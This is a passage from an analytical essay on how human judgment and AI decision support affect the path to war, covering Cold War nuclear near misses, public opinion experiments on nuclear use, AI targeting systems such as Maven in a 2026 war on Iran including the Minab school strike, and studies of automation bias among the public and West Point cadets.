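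On 27 October, American ships surrounded one of the submarines, B-59. The best-known account of what happened next is in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*. Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on board, remembered temperatures of 45 to 50°C, air thick with carbon dioxide, officers fainting one after another, and charges that sounded like a sledgehammer on a metal barrel. After about four hours, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, who could not reach Moscow, ordered the nuclear torpedo readied and shouted that war might already have begun. He then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, and Ivan Maslennikov, the political officer, and decided to surface.

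Orlov mentions no vote, though in the popular version the three officers voted and Arkhipov alone said no. According to a review by Arms Control Wonk, *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the historian Serhii Plokhy writes in *Nuclear Folly* that the three had agreed to vote before firing but does not confirm that they voted. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reported that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order.

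One of those commanders, Ryurik Ketov, later described a different moment of danger, after B-59 had surfaced. In an interview that the National Security Archive (2022) summarizes, Ketov said that Savitsky came up to find American planes and ships all around, thought war had started, and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. A signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, and called Savitsky back. According to Plokhy, a US destroyer was apologizing for a plane that had dropped flares and fired near the submarine. The American Scholar's review of the book suggests that the blocked stairway gave both men time to see the signal.

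These accounts disagree even on whether the order reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. Ketov said it never did, but in Plokhy's account that officer, Anatoly Leonenko, relayed it to the crew. Ketov was not on board B-59, and neither Orlov nor Leonenko saw what happened on the tower.

Arkhipov witnessed the incident but revealed very little about it. His 1997 talk in Moscow, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, left out his own part and did not discuss the nuclear torpedo. He said that a plane's searchlights had blinded the captain, who physically could not give orders. By the time the captain could see again, it was clear that the plane was firing past the submarine. Arkhipov added that if the captain had instinctively ordered a dive, nobody below would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at the submarine or around it.

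Historians draw different conclusions from this. In *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, Svetlana Savranskaya (2005) concludes from eyewitness interviews that conditions at sea might have led the commanders to consider using nuclear weapons more than once. In *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Engelsberg Ideas), Sergey Radchenko calls the evidence "contradictory oral history" and agrees with another historian that the chance of nuclear war from Savitsky's actions was "exceedingly small".

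If Ketov's version is roughly right, human judgment both created the danger and ended it. Savitsky was exhausted and had heard explosions for hours and nothing from Moscow, so his conclusion was not absurd. Arkhipov was just as tired, but he had a better view for a few more seconds, partly because a man was stuck on the stairs.

### Fear, doubt and empathy

Writers who think judgment restrains leaders give several reasons, one of which is fear. Plokhy argues that mutual fear of nuclear war kept Kennedy and Khrushchev from disaster in 1962. Khrushchev had lost a son in the Second World War and was horrified when Fidel Castro hinted at a nuclear strike. Kennedy had served in that war and had recently read a book about the miscalculations of 1914. Radchenko thinks these experiences probably made the crisis less dangerous, though nobody can tell by how much.

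The effect of fear depends on what people are afraid of. Kennedy and Khrushchev feared a nuclear war that either of them might start, so they looked for a way out. Soviet officials in 1983 feared a surprise attack, which makes ambiguous signals look worse and waiting look more dangerous.

Doubt restrains leaders when it makes them wait for better evidence, which they can do only if they have time. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a 2026 commentary in AI Frontiers, notes that Kennedy's advisers proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days of the Cuban crisis and later dropped them. Petrov had only minutes, so even if he doubted the warning, he could not delay his report.

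Empathy here means seeing a situation as a rival sees it, with or without sympathy for the rival. Petrov used it when he asked himself how an American planner would begin a war. Kennedy seems to have used it when he secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey and publicly promised not to invade Cuba, which gave Khrushchev something to show for backing down. Yet mistaken empathy had helped cause the crisis. The United States had put missiles in Turkey and Italy without much protest from Moscow, so Khrushchev, imagining himself in Kennedy's position, wrongly assumed that Kennedy would put up with missiles in Cuba.

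### The nuclear taboo

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes this partly to a nuclear taboo, a norm that treats any use of nuclear weapons as unacceptable. She found that American leaders were acutely aware of the public opposition that followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that this opposition helped keep them from using nuclear weapons against North Korea, China and North Vietnam. *Nuclear Shibboleths* describes the rival explanation as deterrence, above all the risk of nuclear retaliation. The two explanations are hard to separate. North Vietnam had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, which seems to favour the taboo, but its ally the Soviet Union did.

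If there is a taboo against using nuclear weapons, most people should reject their use whatever the military benefit. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested this on Americans in *Atomic Aversion*, a 2013 survey experiment, and found only a weak aversion that depended largely on how useful the weapons would be. In later work, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which a nuclear strike on a city would save about 20,000 American soldiers. More than half preferred the strike.

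*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) used the same scenario with 2,957 American adults and varied the number of soldiers who would die if the ground war went on. Every participant read that the United States would win either way. When the scenario did not mention military deaths, 13.8 per cent preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians. When it predicted 40,000 American deaths, 50 per cent did. Support for a strike that would kill 2 million civilians rose from 14.8 to 35.9 per cent. Even when the scenario predicted only 100 American deaths, more than a fifth of participants chose a nuclear strike.

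The researchers then added the 100,000-death strike to the options for people who had seen only the 2-million-death strike, and total support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6 to 40 per cent. 169 people who had first chosen the ground war switched to the new option, which one participant called "kind of like a bargain". Adding the larger strike for people who had first seen the smaller one barely changed total support. In a real crisis, the officials who draft a leader's options could therefore make nuclear use look moderate without arguing for it.

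These experiments weaken the claim that nuclear use is unthinkable, but about 70 per cent of all choices in the 2026 study were still for the ground war. Support for nuclear use also depends on what people hear beforehand. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found that vivid descriptions of a nuclear blast reduce it. Sagan and Valentino's more recent work, described in CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, suggests that arguments about future strategic consequences may sway people more than abstract moral ones. In Russia, years of official nuclear threats seem to have had little effect on public opinion. Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* reports that public support for using nuclear weapons against NATO did not change significantly after the invasion of Ukraine.

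Ordinary surveys tend to find a stronger nuclear taboo than these scenarios do. Battistelli and Farruggia (2025), in *Public opinion between rearmament and crisis of the nuclear taboo*, argue that people answer a plain question with a considered opinion but react emotionally to a scenario in which soldiers are dying. A leader in a crisis would presumably have both responses.

Citizens do not order nuclear strikes, so their answers matter only if leaders think as they do or listen to them. Another survey experiment suggests that leaders may listen. British members of parliament and American and British government employees imagined advising their head of government after an Iranian chemical attack had killed thousands of troops. Some read that 81 per cent of the public would support a nuclear response, and others that 81 per cent would oppose it. Those told the public would support it were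 significantly more willing to recommend nuclear use. When the scenario was retaliation for a North Korean nuclear strike, public opinion had a significant effect only on the British government employees. If the taboo depends partly on public disapproval, as Tannenwald thought, a public that came to favour a strike could weaken it when it was most needed.

### Refusing orders

An order to escalate also has to pass through people who can object to it. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, calls their independence a safety valve. Subordinates may question an order that does not fit what they can see, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse a plainly unlawful one. Torges argues that replacing them with perfectly loyal machines would let a bad order spread through a whole force without resistance.

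A similar incident occurred on B-130, another of the submarines sent to Cuba. While American destroyers were dropping charges, its captain, Nikolai Shumkov, ordered the torpedoes prepared, including the nuclear one. The officer responsible for the weapon's security warned that the crew could not arm it without permission from headquarters. Shumkov then told his subordinates that he had never meant to fire it, "because we would go up with it if we did". According to the account Burr and Blanton repeat, he gave the order to impress the political officer.

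Subordinates can also be more aggressive than their leaders. The day B-59 surfaced, Soviet forces in Cuba shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane against standing orders. Moscow had been worried enough about its commander on the island to repeatedly forbid him to use nuclear weapons without authorization. Perfectly obedient machines would not have shot down the U-2. They would protect a cautious leader from subordinates who escalate without authorization, although they would also remove a check on a reckless leader.

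### When judgment fails

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output and relied on their own mistaken judgment. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of algorithm aversion, the rejection of automated advice that should be followed, and as a warning against worrying only about the opposite error, automation bias.

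People praise Petrov for overriding a machine because its output did not fit what he believed about the situation, but the *Vincennes* crew did the same thing. Petrov correctly believed that an attack was unlikely, while the crew wrongly believed they were under attack. A rule that people should overrule machines whenever they disagree would not have saved anyone on the airliner, and a rule that they should always accept the machine's output would have required Petrov to report an attack.

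Leaders can make such mistakes even when they have time to deliberate. In 1914, a month passed between Gavrilo Princip's assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June and Austria-Hungary's declaration of war on Serbia on 28 July. Leaders read one another's warnings as bluster, as Fearon's account of the Russian foreign minister shows, and many expected a short war. According to AI Frontiers, they also thought that railways and fast-firing artillery gave attackers a decisive advantage, when in fact these technologies helped defenders. That belief cannot explain the war alone, since European generals had held it through earlier crises that ended peacefully. But it made delay look dangerous in July, and deliberation did little to correct it because both sides shared it.

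### Near misses and selection

A collection of nuclear near misses makes human judgment look almost perfect because, by definition, it excludes any case that ended in nuclear war. It would show restraint every time whether people are very reliable in such moments or have just been lucky so far.

The fact that past nuclear scares did not end in nuclear war is only weak evidence that the risk in each was low. Suppose there have been ten serious scares. The chance of getting through all ten would be about 90 per cent if each had a 1 per cent chance of causing a nuclear war, and about 35 per cent if each had a 10 per cent chance. Survival is therefore less than three times as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one.

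Martin Hellman, an American engineer who works on nuclear risk, thinks we can learn more from how each scare unfolded. He compares the absence of nuclear war to a series of coin tosses that all landed on tails. A coin that teeters on its edge before falling is less reassuring than one that lands flat, and the 1962 crisis was a toss that teetered. Kennedy later put the odds of war in that crisis at between one in three and even. Radchenko replies that nobody can put a number on something that did not happen, and that historians have an incentive to tell these stories dramatically. The dispute over B-59 gives some support to his warning, because anyone trying to judge how close the incident came to war would first have to decide which witnesses to believe.

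Accounts of Cold War false alarms are also biased in the other direction. False alarms were common, but few people have written about officers who saw an obvious fault on a screen and went back to work. Leaving out these cases makes human judgment look more heroic than it usually is, and perhaps less reliable.

Below the nuclear level, the record includes more failures because people survive to investigate them, and it is plainly mixed. In the shooting down of two airliners and the outbreak of the First World War, people had the authority to wait and chose to act. Human judgment is therefore both a safeguard and a source of danger, and the evidence does not show which effect is larger. The evidence does suggest it helped that Petrov knew how his warning system tended to fail, that Arkhipov could see the signal lamp and had the standing to call a captain back, and that Kennedy had days to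 discard his advisers' first ideas. Leaders in 1914 had the time, but too few people around them questioned their shared beliefs.

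## Where AI enters the decisions that lead to war

Petrov's computer raised an alarm, and the *Vincennes*'s combat system identified an aircraft. Newer software drafts plans and ranks targets, which neither of those systems did. Whether it changes human judgment or replaces it, as the third premise holds, depends on which steps it takes over between the first report and the order, and on what people at those steps can still check.

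Erskine and Miller describe two ways AI could contribute directly to a decision to go to war. One is automated self-defence, a form of delegation in which a system's response to an attack may itself begin a war. The other is decision support, which may displace some of the people who used to advise leaders.

With automated self-defence, Astria could be at war before its president woke up. With decision support, the president would still decide whether to send the destroyers, but would rely partly on a machine's estimate. AI also already has an indirect influence, because intelligence agencies use it to collect and analyse information. It can therefore affect what a leader believes even if the leader has never asked for its advice.

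### From collection to execution

At the collection stage, software can go through far more images and intercepts than people can and mark the ones that seem to matter. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US military's Maven Smart System combines data from satellites and other sensors and automatically highlights images for analysts to review. Analysts can check a highlighted image by looking at it, but the images the software passed over are much harder to check because nobody has a reason to open them. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's language model Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

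Threat assessment means working out what the evidence implies, such as a 70 per cent chance that the Belmari patrol ship rammed the frigate on purpose. Analysts can compare that figure with other evidence, like the damage to the patrol ship. They may struggle to find out why the software produced it, because the reasoning of a model trained on thousands of radar tracks may not be open to inspection. There is less evidence that AI is used at this stage. Erskine and Miller cite reports that the consultancy Rhombus Power, and contractors working with US special forces, have tested software that predicts adversaries' attacks, including the Taliban's. These tests indicate interest in such forecasts but don't establish that a government relied on one.

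Software can also draft options. Kahn and colleagues include this among the tasks that military decision-support systems can now assist with, but add that most such systems are still in research and development. The American company Scale AI promotes Defense Llama, its version of a Meta language model, for planning military operations and understanding an adversary's weaknesses. A general can easily reject a bad option on a list, but has to think of a good option independently to notice that it is missing. In Astria, the list left out waiting a day, and nobody thought of it.

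When an AI system recommends an action, it ranks the options. Ukraine's Delta, GisArta and Kropyva systems combine battlefield data and produce recommendations, and Israel has used systems called Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets in Gaza. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, Maven identified top-priority targets in that war and helped choose the weapons. All of these systems help to fight wars that have already begun. To check a ranking, a person has to know the criteria behind it. Software that ranked Astria's options by military value alone would put a strike on the Belmari base above a telephone call.

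Maven passes strike requests up the chain of command, and a human still decides whether to approve them. The officer at the top can refuse a request or ask for more evidence, but mostly sees the case for the strike as the staff and the software have put it together, and may not know what they left out.

At the execution stage, many drones and other weapons can already engage targets automatically, the political scientist Jon Lindsay (2023) notes in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*. Automated self-defence systems go straight from assessing a threat to acting on it, so nobody authorizes the particular act. People can check only the rules beforehand and the results afterwards. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, thinks militaries neglect the results. He told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the biggest risk is "whether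 anyone checks the answer afterwards", whoever or whatever made the decision.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers found possible targets, confirmed what they were, set aside those they could not lawfully attack, ranked the rest and assigned them to units that fired at practice targets. Without the software, they would have done much of this by hand.

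Probasco reports that the corps, using about twenty people, matched the performance of the US targeting cell from the Iraq war that began in 2003. That cell had more than two thousand staff, and many regard it as the most efficient in US military history. But the corps achieved its result in exercises, without a real enemy trying to deceive or kill the people involved. Probasco explains how the Army built the system, largely from interviews with people who worked on it, and did not measure how often the system was wrong. The figure of twenty also excludes the employees of at least 21 companies that helped build Maven.

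The comparison shows that a much smaller staff can run the process, but not how much judgment was lost with the other two thousand people. Some of them presumably copied data from one system to another, which software can do without any loss of judgment, but others may have been in a position to notice that a building on the list looked wrong.

Army leaders hope that Maven will help firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. If twenty people shared that work equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

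### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to O'Connor, they struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours, and 13,000 by the end of the first month. Kahn and colleagues write that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it used to take. Akram-Boshar (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* that the US government said, in a lawsuit over a data centre, that it had also used Elon Musk's AI to enable strikes on Iran.

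A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but each target could have received a longer review because many people can review different targets at once. Twenty reviewers working around the clock could give each target nearly 29 minutes, and two hundred could give each nearly five hours. A commander who had to approve every strike personally that day would have an average of 86 seconds for each, even without sleeping. The reviewers could also have started months earlier. After the first day the average fell to a little over 400 targets a day, which suggests that the opening attack drew on a list the military had already prepared.

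The strike rate alone is therefore not enough to tell whether people reviewed targets carefully, though it does mean that no single senior officer could have examined every case closely on the day. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. He may be right, but a similar earlier claim seems to have been wrong. Early reports said Israeli operators spent only seconds on each target that Lavender suggested. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect, and that Lavender's use reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had decided to accept. If so, the commanders made the most important judgment before Lavender suggested any particular target.

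### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead differ. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The same article says a separate UN communication cited information that at least 168 people had died. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. O'Connor gives 156 dead, including 120 children. In March, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) noted that Iranian state media had reported at least 175. In the first days, AFP's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026) reported that the agency could not reach the site to verify any figure.

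President Trump at first blamed Iran. The UN mission concluded that two cruise missiles had hit the school in a US airstrike, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. According to Airwars, the United States had not, as of June, formally admitted harming civilians there, but had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base.

Most explanations of the strike on a school in Iran begin with an outdated record. Some years before the war, an American intelligence analyst noticed that a site the military had listed as an Iranian naval facility had changed, and entered a note in a digital tool. The tool wasn't linked to the official database the military uses to pick targets, so commanders never got the correction. This account comes from Bloomberg's anonymous sources, as summarized in Russian in *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом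 по школе в Иране* (Shafirko, 2026). In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan also considers old intelligence a more likely cause than AI itself.

In October, Bloomberg's sources described a larger role for Maven. According to EconoTimes' summary of their account, Maven recommended attacking the school on the first day because military records still labelled it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. In the same account, some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and specialists in civilian harm, whose team had been reduced, never assessed the site. Bloomberg described Maven as informing a decision that people made, and did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said he believed a person had made the final decision.

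These accounts are compatible. Maven could have worked as designed but used a bad record, while the people using it relied on it too heavily. A staff working by hand from the same database might also have attacked the school. The pace of the first day can't explain why the correction got lost, since the military had years to link the two systems. But pace may have mattered at the end, when somebody with an hour to spare could have looked at a recent image and seen a playground.

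The official inquiry could settle some of this, but the Pentagon has kept it private. The military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the site of the school, a US official told the Associated Press (2026). Members of Congress said that the officer in charge submitted a first version of the report in April and that Central Command had held it since, according to a CNN story carried by Egypt Independent. In July, lawmakers wanted the findings made public (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to wait until after the 3 November midterm elections to release them. On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the findings were still unreleased.

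### Cabinets, intelligence estimates and war plans

The reports on Maven in Iran describe how the United States fought after Trump had ordered an attack. None describes software advising him on whether to attack. Targeting software can still influence that choice, because a military that can hit a thousand targets on the first day gives a president an option that a slower staff could not have prepared. Feldstein thinks that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory, and that the war on Iran surprised them for that reason. If so, Maven may have made war look more promising. But Feldstein was giving an opinion, and did not cite evidence of what Trump or his advisers believed.

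Public evidence that cabinets use AI consists mostly of plans and promises. Erskine and Miller point to agreements in late 2024 that brought language models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI into American defence work. Palantir, which makes the software behind Maven, promised that Anthropic's models would help officials "in their decision-making processes". OpenAI and the weapons company Anduril promised "faster, more accurate decisions in high-pressure situations". These statements describe what the companies hoped to sell and do not establish that a head of government has used a model to decide on war. Such use may be secret, since governments are far more willing to announce how many targets they have struck than to publish the minutes of a war cabinet.

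The evidence is stronger for war planning, at least for target lists. According to Bloomberg's sources, Maven cut the time needed to prepare a proposed list from hours to minutes. Target lists are part of planning a campaign, but they do not determine what the campaign is for or when it should stop. By July, Central Command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still fighting in November.

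In the spring of 2026, an analyst at a US special operations command used AI to work out what a Chinese ship near the Middle East was carrying. The AI wrongly indicated that the cargo included nuclear weapon components, and the analyst repeated the claim in an intelligence report. The military sent aircraft and prepared to board the ship before anyone established that the report was false. This account comes from CNN, as relayed by Walker (2026) in *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China*.

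One anonymous source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war", though boarding a cargo ship need not lead to war, even between nuclear powers. The preparations matter whether or not China would have fought, because a mistake in threat assessment quickly led to plans for using force against another state's ship. The mistake reached commanders in a report written by an analyst, which may have looked no different from one based on an informant or an intercept. In Astria, two offices moved "low confidence" into the second paragraph. A report that does not mention its reliance on AI omits information just as important to the reader.

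### Prediction and judgment

Lindsay and the economist Avi Goldfarb have argued that better AI makes human judgment more important in war. *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) separates two things that people often conflate when they talk about a machine "deciding". Prediction uses available information to fill in missing information, as when software identifies a ship in a blurred photograph. Judgment, in their economic sense, means deciding how much each possible outcome matters. Lindsay's later article gives the example of a weather forecast. The forecast can estimate the chance of rain, but the decision to carry an umbrella also depends on how much one minds getting wet and how much one dislikes carrying an umbrella.

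Suppose software tells Astria's president that there is a 70 per cent chance the ramming was deliberate. The president is considering whether to seize a Belmari ship. Letting a deliberate attack pass would cost Astria 10, in whatever units the president likes, because Belmar would try again. Seizing a ship after a mere accident would cost 30, because it would create a crisis over nothing. The expected costs are:

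- Holding back: 0.7 × 10 = 7
- Seizing a ship: 0.3 × 30 = 9

The president should hold back. A successor who put the harm of a needless crisis at 20 would calculate the expected harm of seizing a ship as 0.3 × 20 = 6, and should seize one. Both leaders have the same forecast, but the president would need it to exceed 75 per cent before acting, and the successor about 67 per cent. Better software cannot determine which threshold is right.

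As AI makes prediction easier, good data and sound judgment should therefore become more valuable. Minab fits this argument. Because the software could produce a target list in minutes, it mattered more to have a correct record and a specialist with the authority to object. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the military had neither when it needed them. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that judgment becomes more valuable, but a government can still fail to provide it.

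Lindsay also doubts that war suits automation, drawing on eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell identified as favourable to machine learning. The task should have well-defined inputs and outputs, many past examples, clear goals and feedback, and a pattern that changes slowly. It should tolerate some error and not require long chains of common-sense reasoning, a detailed explanation of each decision, or physical dexterity.

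Astria's choice about seizing a ship meets almost none of these conditions. There are few comparable collisions to learn from, the cabinet disagrees about what it wants, and parliament will demand reasons. Belmar may also change its behaviour once it learns how Astria responds. Lindsay thinks tolerance for error is the easiest condition to meet, except in nuclear operations, because commanders accept that some bombs will miss. Lindsay adds, in line with bargaining theory, that the outbreak of war is a sign that somebody's predictions failed.

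Automated self-defence is also hard to test, a problem Lindsay takes from the computer scientist David Parnas. In the 1980s Parnas resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American project to shoot down ballistic missiles automatically. He argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before the war in which it had to work. Other military software becomes reliable because people repair it in use. Trucks that carried computers in Vietnam, for example, still had debugging notes on their walls. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for repairs. Today's machine learning is very different from the software Parnas knew, but a government still cannot rehearse a real nuclear crisis.

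Lindsay's account explains the pattern of use fairly well. Armed forces have the most success with AI where they have turned a problem into a stable routine, and preparing target lists is closer to a routine than deciding whether to go to war. The account would be harder to defend if governments began to rely on software for decisions about going to war, with good results.

### When software drafts the advice

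Language models make prediction harder to separate from judgment. Lindsay counts them as prediction machines because they generate text by statistical prediction. That reasonably describes how they produce words, but the words can contain judgments. Suppose the Astrian defence staff asks a model for a one-page memo and gets back: "Escort the vessels. Seizing a ship would risk a crisis out of proportion to the incident." The second sentence puts a high weight on avoiding a needless crisis. Neither the president nor anyone else in Astria chose that weight, and the memo contains no number that they could change.

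Goldfarb and Lindsay could answer that the president's judgment still decides, because the president can read the memo and disagree, and that human advisers also slip their own values into memos, as the colonel did by leaving out the option of waiting. This is a fair reply about the final choice, but it is less convincing about the earlier steps, where a model may already have selected the evidence and the options. Marijan argues that AI increasingly shapes which information gets priority, which options look credible and how much time people have to think. A president who carefully weighs three drafted options has exercised judgment, but only over what reached the desk. With the colonel, superiors could at least have asked why waiting would look weak, and known from his career what advice to expect.

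Erskine and Miller also warn that leaders may defer more to the models' well-written output than to a bare number, because it reads as if someone had sought the truth and weighed the ethics. Experiments are needed to measure how far people actually do this.

Language models also make some of Lindsay's eight conditions less of a barrier to using AI. An older system needed thousands of labelled collisions to assess the one in the strait. A language model can write a plausible assessment of an unprecedented crisis using general knowledge of history, law and naval practice. But feedback is still scarce, because wars are rare and, when a crisis ends peacefully, nobody learns for certain what the rejected options would have done. A government can now get fluent advice on whether to fight, but it has very few cases against which to test that advice.

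## When people follow or reject machine advice

People can rely on a machine's advice too much or too little, and either mistake could make a crisis worse. Researchers have studied both for decades, but until recently they seldom used military tasks or military participants.

### Over-reliance, aversion and calibration

Automation bias means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead to an error of commission, in which a person acts on bad advice. Astria's analysts would make this error if they ignored the odd damage to the patrol ship and reported a deliberate ramming because software had flagged one. It can also lead to an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. An officer who watched only the radar tracks that software had highlighted might miss a Belmari ship in distress.

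In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe both human and machine failures, in which a decision aid made an error and the organization's established practice was to default to the automated settings.

The *Vincennes* crew made the opposite error, algorithm aversion, when they rejected a correct identification. Rejecting advice can also be right, as it was when Petrov dismissed a false warning. People use advice well when their reliance on it matches its quality, which researchers call calibration.

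Suppose an analyst has to say whether ships are friendly or hostile and is right 70 per cent of the time. A program is right 85 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the analyst's. When the two disagree, exactly one is right. The program alone is right in 0.85 × 0.30 = 25.5 per cent of all cases, and the analyst alone in 0.15 × 0.70 = 10.5 per cent. The program is therefore right in about 71 per cent of disagreements, and the analyst should normally accept its answer. If the program were right only 55 per cent of the time, it would be right in about a third of disagreements, and analysts should normally keep their own answer. An analyst who has information about the case that the program lacks, as Petrov did, has a reason to depart from either rule.

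Complete reliance on a machine can be well calibrated. US Navy pilots taking off from a carrier in an F/A-18 keep their hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the angle better than they can and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. Lauren Kahn (2025) uses this example in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* to argue that human control is sometimes less safe. The Navy can be confident in the computer because it has launched a great many aircraft, but no government has a comparable record for machine advice about whether to seize a ship.

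### Why a better system may get less scrutiny

A more accurate system deserves more trust, but people may trust it too much. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A likely reason is that operators who have checked a system a hundred times and found no mistakes see little point in checking again.

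Suppose a system produces 1,000 reports, of which 100 are wrong. An analyst checks them all and catches 90 of the errors, so 10 wrong reports reach the commander. An upgrade then cuts the errors to 20 per 1,000 reports. After months of finding almost no errors, the analyst stops checking, and all 20 reach the commander. The commander now receives twice as many wrong reports, even though the system makes a fifth as many errors.

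If the upgrade had cut the errors to five, the commander would have been better off even without any checking, and the analyst would have been right to spend the time elsewhere. Less scrutiny is therefore not always a sign of bias. It becomes dangerous if the remaining errors are concentrated in unfamiliar situations. Software that is nearly perfect on routine patrols may do much worse in the first real crisis, when users still trust it based on its performance on patrols. The finding about varying accuracy suggests letting operators see the system fail during training as a precaution.

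### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn suspected that people who know a little about AI would trust it most. Their theory draws on the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. They expected people with no knowledge of AI to be wary of it, people with a little to trust it too much, and people with a lot to judge better how far to trust it.

They tested this in 2022 on 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail to decide whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to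 answer. In most of these rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

The researchers combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into a single score. Among people with the lowest scores, the estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent. It rose to 25 per cent as scores increased, then fell to 16 per cent among people with the highest scores. The pattern was more pronounced for familiarity alone, where the chance of switching rose from 19 to 29 per cent, then fell to 22.

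This fits the theory, but half of the advice was correct, so switching does not by itself show bias. The drop from 25 to 16 per cent could mean that knowledgeable people judged advice better or that they were more stubborn. A further result suggests better judgment. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches to the algorithm's advice that corrected a mistake rather than introducing one rose with AI background, from about half to nearly 70 per cent.

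The top of the curve is also based on few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

Confidence in one's own ability also mattered. People who got every practice round wrong switched their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right. The average participant identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, hardly better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason not to defer to an adviser.

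### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey in return for a very small amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

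The experiment had nine conditions. In eight of them, participants got advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" (which the researchers call high confidence) or was still being tested and trained (low confidence), and the advice was either right or wrong. In the ninth, participants heard that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

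The researchers then classified what people did with AI advice. They counted following wrong advice as automation bias and rejecting correct advice as algorithm aversion. The other two outcomes were correct use and correct rejection. For this part they used only the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
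| Rate of switching, all advice | 0.065 | 0.116 |
| After high-confidence advice | 0.085 | 0.117 |
| After low-confidence advice | 0.046 | 0.114 |
| After AI advice | 0.065 | 0.121 |
| After human advice | 0.061 | 0.111 |
| Automation bias, share of AI trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Algorithm aversion, share of the same trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets changed their answers only slightly more than half as often as the public did. How well tested the adviser was affected how often the cadets switched, but whether it was a machine made almost no difference. Neither factor had much effect on how often the public switched.

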